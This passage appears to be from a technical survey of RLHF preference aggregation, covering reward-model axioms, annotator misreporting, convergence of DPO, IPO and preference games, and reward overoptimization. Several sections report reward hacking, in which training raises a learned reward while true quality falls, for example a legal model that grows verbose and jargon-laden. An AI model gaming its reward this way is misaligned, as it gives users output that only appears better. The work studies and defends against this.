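Three reward functions that follow the 100 annotators' three rankings, with weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, are perfectly calibrated for those annotators. Drawing one at random according to these weights and giving its highest-scoring response produces A 55% of the time, B 40% and C 5%. But the alternative population in the first section has the same preference matrix, so a collection of reward functions that follows that population's rankings is also perfectly calibrated, and it would produce A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%.

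A small set of reward functions is enough for a good approximation. If we copy the rankings of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k), just as in a poll of k people. Some set of 25 therefore has a typical error of no more than ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the paper adds reward models one at a time, fitting each to the remaining error. In its experiments, the sets built this way were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function.

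The table compares the average utility of several policies in the two cases, for annotators who always follow their rankings.

| Policy | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Always A (Nash) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always B (highest Borda score) | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Each response in proportion to first choices | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| A for the 55 annotators, B for the other 45 | 0.995 | 0.635 |

Of the three policies that treat everyone alike, the proportional policy has the smallest worst ratio, at 1.5, compared with 1.7 for always answering A and 3.9 for always answering B, though it isn't best in either case. In this example, representing minorities also helps protect against not knowing how much people care. The last policy does better than any single response in both cases, but it requires knowing who is asking.

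Developers could get the same result without that knowledge by showing both A and B and letting the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026) study this approach in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. A policy generates k responses, and it wins if the user likes at least one of them as much as a rival's single response. They prove that the highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every rival is k/(k + 1), and that k independent samples from one suitable policy achieve it.

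That policy is the symmetric equilibrium of the group-comparison game from the section on Nash equilibria, with k + 1 players. By symmetry, each player wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can do better by switching. For the 100 annotators and k = 2, the policy answers A 65% of the time and B 35%, and two samples from it lose to any single response at most a third of the time. The ordinary Nash policy gains nothing from a second sample, because it gives A both times and still loses to B 45% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that in some cases no number of extra samples raises the Nash policy's guarantee noticeably above one half.

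### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have. One is Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers i to j, the rule ranks i above j. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores violate pairwise majority consistency for the 100 annotators because they put B above A. They satisfy Pareto optimality as long as each response's score can be adjusted independently, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score.

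*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that restricting the reward model to weighted sums of fixed text features can violate even Pareto optimality. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses, every annotator can prefer one response to another while the reward with the lowest loss ranks the pair the other way. This can happen even when each annotator's own ranking follows a weighted sum of the same features and the algorithm has every annotator's verdict on every pair.

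Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator and a limit on the length of the weight vector. For example, suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator values each at half the first feature plus the second. This gives values of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator prefers the third response to the second. If the weight vector must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The third response then gets a reward of −0.09, below the second response's 0. Two of the three comparisons depend mainly on the first feature, so the fit puts almost all the weight on it. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary, because when they disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large reward gap in either direction, which keeps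 the weights small.

A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. Each construction tailors its data to the reward model, so the theorems don't show how often a large network would fail on ordinary comparisons. Real reward models usually also learn their features during training. Under further assumptions, linear rewards become Pareto optimal if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, but majority consistency can still fail.

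Many annotators rarely agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the annotators. A reward model could then go against both principles by preferring an answer that is less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

Another option is to change the aggregation rule. Ge and colleagues propose filling a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there while respecting every unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms if each annotator's ranking fits a linear reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption by letting each response's reward deviate from the linear formula and minimizing the total deviation. These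 deviations can't help with responses the model hasn't seen, so a second version also penalizes the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong. On real data with labels from individual annotators, the linear part violated the axioms 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

Routine data cleaning can also change the rule. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses by their number of majority wins. For the 100 annotators, that would put A first instead of B.

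### Annotators who misreport

All these targets assume that annotators answer honestly. An earlier section showed that misreporting can change which response a reward model favors, and it can also change the equilibrium of a preference game. In the cycle example, 20 annotators rank C first, B second and A last, and the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. If those 20 claimed to prefer A to B, the majority for A over B would grow from 55% to 75%, and the probabilities would become 20%, 30% and 50%. C, their favorite, would be three times as likely and A, their least favorite, would be less likely, so they would gain regardless of how much they liked B.

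A rule is strategyproof if no one can get a better outcome by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules for a model that makes many choices between two options, when people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. It shows that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which outcomes are available to you, and the rule gives you the one your report ranks highest. Misreporting can't add outcomes to the menu and might get you a worse one from it.

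Random dictatorship, which follows the report of one randomly chosen person, is strategyproof. If you are chosen, an honest report gets you your favorite outcome, and otherwise your report has no effect. For the 100 annotators, it gives the proportional policy in the table above. Another strategyproof rule takes a separate majority vote on each choice the model will face. It counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. This works because every choice has just two options. With three or more, majority votes on pairs can form a cycle, and the rule would need some way to break it.

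Both rules need reports that identify each person's preferences, which a pool of anonymous comparisons doesn't provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues also don't address how to estimate preferences from noisy labels, though they cite an approximately strategyproof method for that setting by Kleine Buening and colleagues. How much any of this matters depends on who supplies the labels. A paid contractor has little to gain from misreporting, but people who rate the answers of a model they use have a stake in how it behaves.

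## Does faster convergence make a model better aligned?

Faster convergence makes a model better aligned if four premises hold. The first is that training meets the assumptions of the convergence theorem. The second is that the target doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of data, reference policy or penalty. The third is that the target reflects the recorded preferences, and the fourth is that those preferences reflect what people want.

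Each premise is doubtful for language models. Most of the theorems assume that win rates are known exactly and that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, and neither is true in real training runs. For the 100 annotators, the fitted reward's top response switches from B to A if developers show C rarely enough, and the regularized preference game makes the same switch once β falls below 0.18. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these annotators' choices, and the Nash policy always gives the response that 45 of them rank last. Raters also sometimes reward flattery and miss hidden errors.

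Convergence can still help, because an imperfect target may be far better than the starting model. The benefit depends on how large the target's flaws are relative to the errors that a better algorithm removes.

### What a faster rate can reduce

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let U be a policy's average utility. The trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy then satisfies

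U(best) − U(trained) ≤ |U(trained) − U(target)| + [U(best) − U(target)]

The first term on the right is the optimization error in utility, and the bracket is the target's own shortfall. A faster rate shrinks only the optimization error. Many of the theorems bound the KL divergence D between the trained policy and the target. By Pinsker's inequality, their average utilities then differ by at most √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.0002 puts the trained policy within 0.01 of the target's utility. The bound also limits how much better than the target the trained policy can be, so a policy that close to a poor target is also poor.

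A policy that has not reached the target can be better than the target. The table shows this for the two utility assignments in the previous section. The 55 annotators who rank A first like B almost as much in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Every policy is the exact optimum for its β, with a uniform reference policy and no estimation error.

| β | Nash, first case | Nash, second case | RLHF, first case | RLHF, second case |
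|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

In the first case, lowering β improves the regularized Nash policy while probability shifts away from C, then makes it worse as probability moves from B to A. The policy's utility peaks at about 0.71 near β = 0.15, and when β is below about 0.035, the policy is worse than the untrained one. RLHF has the same problem in the second case. Developers can't use the comparisons to tell the two cases apart, so they can't choose the best β from them.

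The same thing can happen during a single training run. One example is repeated IPO at β = 0.1, with all responses drawn from the current policy and the reference policy fully refreshed in each round. In the first case, average utility rises from 0.63 to 0.82 after one round, then falls to 0.81, 0.76, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.63 over the next five, and eventually approaches 0.55. An algorithm that reached the sixth round's policy in one round would skip the best policies, which come earlier.

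*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimizing a learned reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The policies over three responses form a triangle, and average reward is a linear function on it. If the learned and true rewards are positively related, moving straight toward higher learned reward raises the true reward at first. But the policy eventually reaches an edge of the triangle and must then move along it toward the corner that the learned reward favors, and the true reward can fall along the way. In simulations of small decision problems with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The fall was less likely when the two rewards were more similar.

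### Overoptimization of learned rewards

In language models, this pattern is called overoptimization. Training keeps raising a learned reward while response quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

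They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

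In this design, a single consistent scorer labels the data without mistakes. The decline therefore happens because the proxy, a smaller model trained on limited data, fails to copy the gold model. More data and a larger proxy should reduce this decline, but the decline in the running example happens even with unlimited data.

Models trained with DPO and IPO can get worse in the same way, even though these methods have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the divergence from the reference policy grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of one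 pass through the data. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other methods, and hardly at all for the largest IPO model.

More recent work has asked how much optimization a given dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They modeled the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

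s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. The best gold score in their experiments grew roughly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as growth in proportion to its square root.

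Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), and warn that a larger K risks overoptimization. But the proxy in their proof is the average true reward given the data, so whenever the average proxy score rises, the expected true reward rises by the same amount. The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why true reward would decline. A decline requires a proxy that systematically overrates some responses, as an ordinary fitted reward model can.

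An imperfect proxy isn't always harmful. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong about every response but still ranks them perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns for best-of-n as n grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. It states a theorem that no more complicated pattern is possible, whatever the true reward.

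This theorem needs another condition. Suppose that a response is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is otherwise worth 0. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 at n = 50, and exceeds 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a developer who sees quality start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

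*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that overoptimization is consistent across training methods and model sizes. It can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on a larger test had fallen 43 percentage points, and its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence recorded at step 45 was only 0.007, but training software often averages this figure over tokens, so the divergence for a whole answer may have been much larger.

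### When a KL penalty fails to protect

The KL penalty is the standard defense against errors in the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It only made the score level off sooner, much as early stopping would, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How much a penalty helps depends on how the errors in the proxy reward are distributed. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the declines they found in the true reward must have had another cause.

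*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can go wrong when extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

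To build such a policy, raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. These rewards then contribute at least c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / (reference probability of exceeding t) )

Suppose the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t², and let c = 10. At t = 10,000, the new policy produces these extreme responses once in 1,000 tries, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.01. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00015. If the reference probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 10 as t grew.

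If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference policy, despite its enormous proxy reward. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum is also undefined, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

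Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. This failure is therefore not an immediate concern for these two models. But the reassuring theorem requires independent errors, and the team doubts that real errors are independent. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length.

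Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO and preference games can't have a heavy-tailed payoff. They avoid the failure that heavy tails cause, but they can still converge to a response that a preference model wrongly favors.

### Pessimism about uncertain responses

A pessimistic algorithm lowers its estimate of a response's value when it has little data about that response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score. On grade-school math problems, ordinary best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version's kept improving.

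*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, which applies pessimism to DPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each. It then puts the policies on a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value any policy assigns it. A response that scores highly under one policy only because of a few lucky comparisons therefore gains little.

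The guarantee compares PEPO's policy with any other policy π*, using the true reward minus the usual KL penalty. With N comparisons, the shortfall is of order √(C/N), ignoring factors that depend on the number of prompts and responses and the range of rewards. For a single prompt, C is

the sum over responses y of π*(y)² / π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that supplied the responses. Suppose that 1% of the responses in the data are C and the rest are split equally between A and B. A policy that always answers B has a coverage factor of about 2, and one that always answers C has a factor of 100. PEPO can compete with always answering B at a cost that depends on the 2. Known guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the worst-covered policy, and so on the 100.

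This protects only against estimation error. The theorem assumes that a true reward exists and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't cover the 100 annotators. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, PEPO's policies would all agree, the pessimism would disappear, and PEPO would converge to DPO's target for these annotators.

The theorem also assumes an adjustable probability for each response, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Even with one prompt and three responses, 95% confidence would require 19 separate policies. Barla and colleagues got good results with two or three policies in their experiments, and found that adding more hurt some models because each policy had less data.

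The experiments are encouraging despite this mismatch. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through UltraFeedback and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stabilized. At its best point, PEPO's win rate was 76% when the starting model was a Llama model and 87% when it was a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. The gains probably come more from the practical benefit of combining several models than from the theorem.

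### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping is the simplest protection, but developers need to know when quality begins to fall, and the obvious signal, loss on held-out comparisons, is unreliable. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss gave a worse model than stopping at another point in the same run. Zhang and Ranganath explain in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) that DPO's loss can improve while the win rate falls, partly because the loss doesn't account for probability that moves to responses outside the dataset. They recommend using win rate instead to choose among saved versions of a model.

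Two other methods calculate a stopping point but need information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues treat the learned and true rewards as vectors and assume the angle between them is at most a known value θ. They measure the distance the policy has moved by the change in how often it takes each action in each state. Training stops when the gain in learned reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the learned reward vector.

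This rule prevented every decline in the simulations, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. Reward is lost because the rule stops optimization as soon as any true reward consistent with the assumed limit could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule no longer protects against declines if the assumed limit is too small.

Khalaf and colleagues instead use true scores for a sample of responses to find the n at which average true reward stops rising. This is practical when a slow, accurate judge can score the sample and a fast reward model can score the rest. The result is only as good as the judge's scores. In the earlier example, where average true reward falls after n = 3 and later rises again, the method could also settle on the early peak.

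### The case for convergence guarantees

Zhang and Ranganath provide good evidence that optimization can be the main bottleneck. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 72 settings that varied the dataset, the payoff, the penalty weight and the source of the preference estimates. All the objectives rewarded beating the starting model. Training loss predicted the final win rate (p < 0.001), but none of the choices that define the target reliably did. Replacing the estimated preferences with the exact judge used for evaluation did not consistently help. In these experiments, a more reliable optimizer would probably have helped more than a better target.

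The same judge labeled the data and evaluated the models, so the experiments could not reveal a difference between that judge's preferences and what people want. They are evidence of how well training optimizes its objective, but they don't test whether that objective is right.

A known target is also useful regardless of convergence speed, because developers can examine it before training, at least for a short list of responses. In the example of the 100 annotators, developers can work out how often RLHF and the regularized preference game would each give B, and decide which result they prefer. If neither is acceptable, they can change the objective.

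Convergence guarantees also make failures easier to diagnose. If a model behaves badly after provably reaching its target, the fault must lie in the data or the objective, not in the learning rate, random seed or length of training, which could also be the cause if the run had stopped short. For a version of their constrained method, Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee that separates the errors caused by the network's limits, finite data and incomplete optimization. Under further assumptions, the guarantee bounds the optimization error using the gap between the achieved training loss and the best available loss.

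A developer who wants a cautious model can choose a cautious target. In the first utility case, converging at β = 0.15 is better than converging at β = 0.01. The policy that repeated IPO reaches after one round, with a utility of 0.82, is also the exact target of ordinary IPO with uniform comparisons. Such a target is easier to reproduce than a run stopped by hand because it depends less on tuning.

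### The case against

The main argument against faster convergence is that slow optimization may have been protecting users. Developers tune the length of training, the learning rate and the penalty to suit their existing algorithms. If they keep those settings for a new algorithm that makes ten times as much progress per step, a run that used to stop near the peak of the model's actual quality could go far past it. The learned reward would keep improving, so the usual training charts would not show the problem.

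A stronger KL penalty may not reproduce this protection. A slow algorithm mostly changes the probabilities of responses it samples often. A response that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries can dominate the exact optimum if the reward model overrates it enough, but an ordinary run would never sample it. Methods that search for rare, high-scoring responses, such as the explorer policy in ENPO, remove this accidental safeguard. Whether they help or do harm depends on whether the reward model scores those responses accurately, and comparison data usually contain little evidence about them.

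The protection that slow convergence provides by accident is a poor safety measure, because it disappears whenever someone improves the optimizer or trains for longer. This is a good reason to replace it with a deliberate limit, but not to remove it before that limit is in place.

### What evidence would decide

The two sides predict different results for an experiment that none of the studies above ran in full. Researchers would train models using several algorithms that have the same target but converge at different speeds, save each model throughout training, and measure every saved version's quality and distance from the target. The judges of quality would need to be independent of the training data and have more time and information than the original annotators. If quality rose all the way to the target, faster convergence would be an improvement, but if quality peaked earlier, the target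 would be flawed.

Repeating the experiment with more comparisons would help identify what causes the decline. If the cause is estimation error, the peak should move closer to the target as the data grow, and pessimism should help. If the cause is the way the target combines people's preferences, as in the running example, more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the decline.

The researchers should also compare the best model from a slow, interrupted run with models trained to convergence under a range of stronger penalties. If one of the converged models is at least as good, developers can have both the protection of early stopping and the guarantee. If the model from the interrupted run is consistently better, slow optimization protects users in a way that the penalty doesn't, and developers should understand how before they give up slow optimization.
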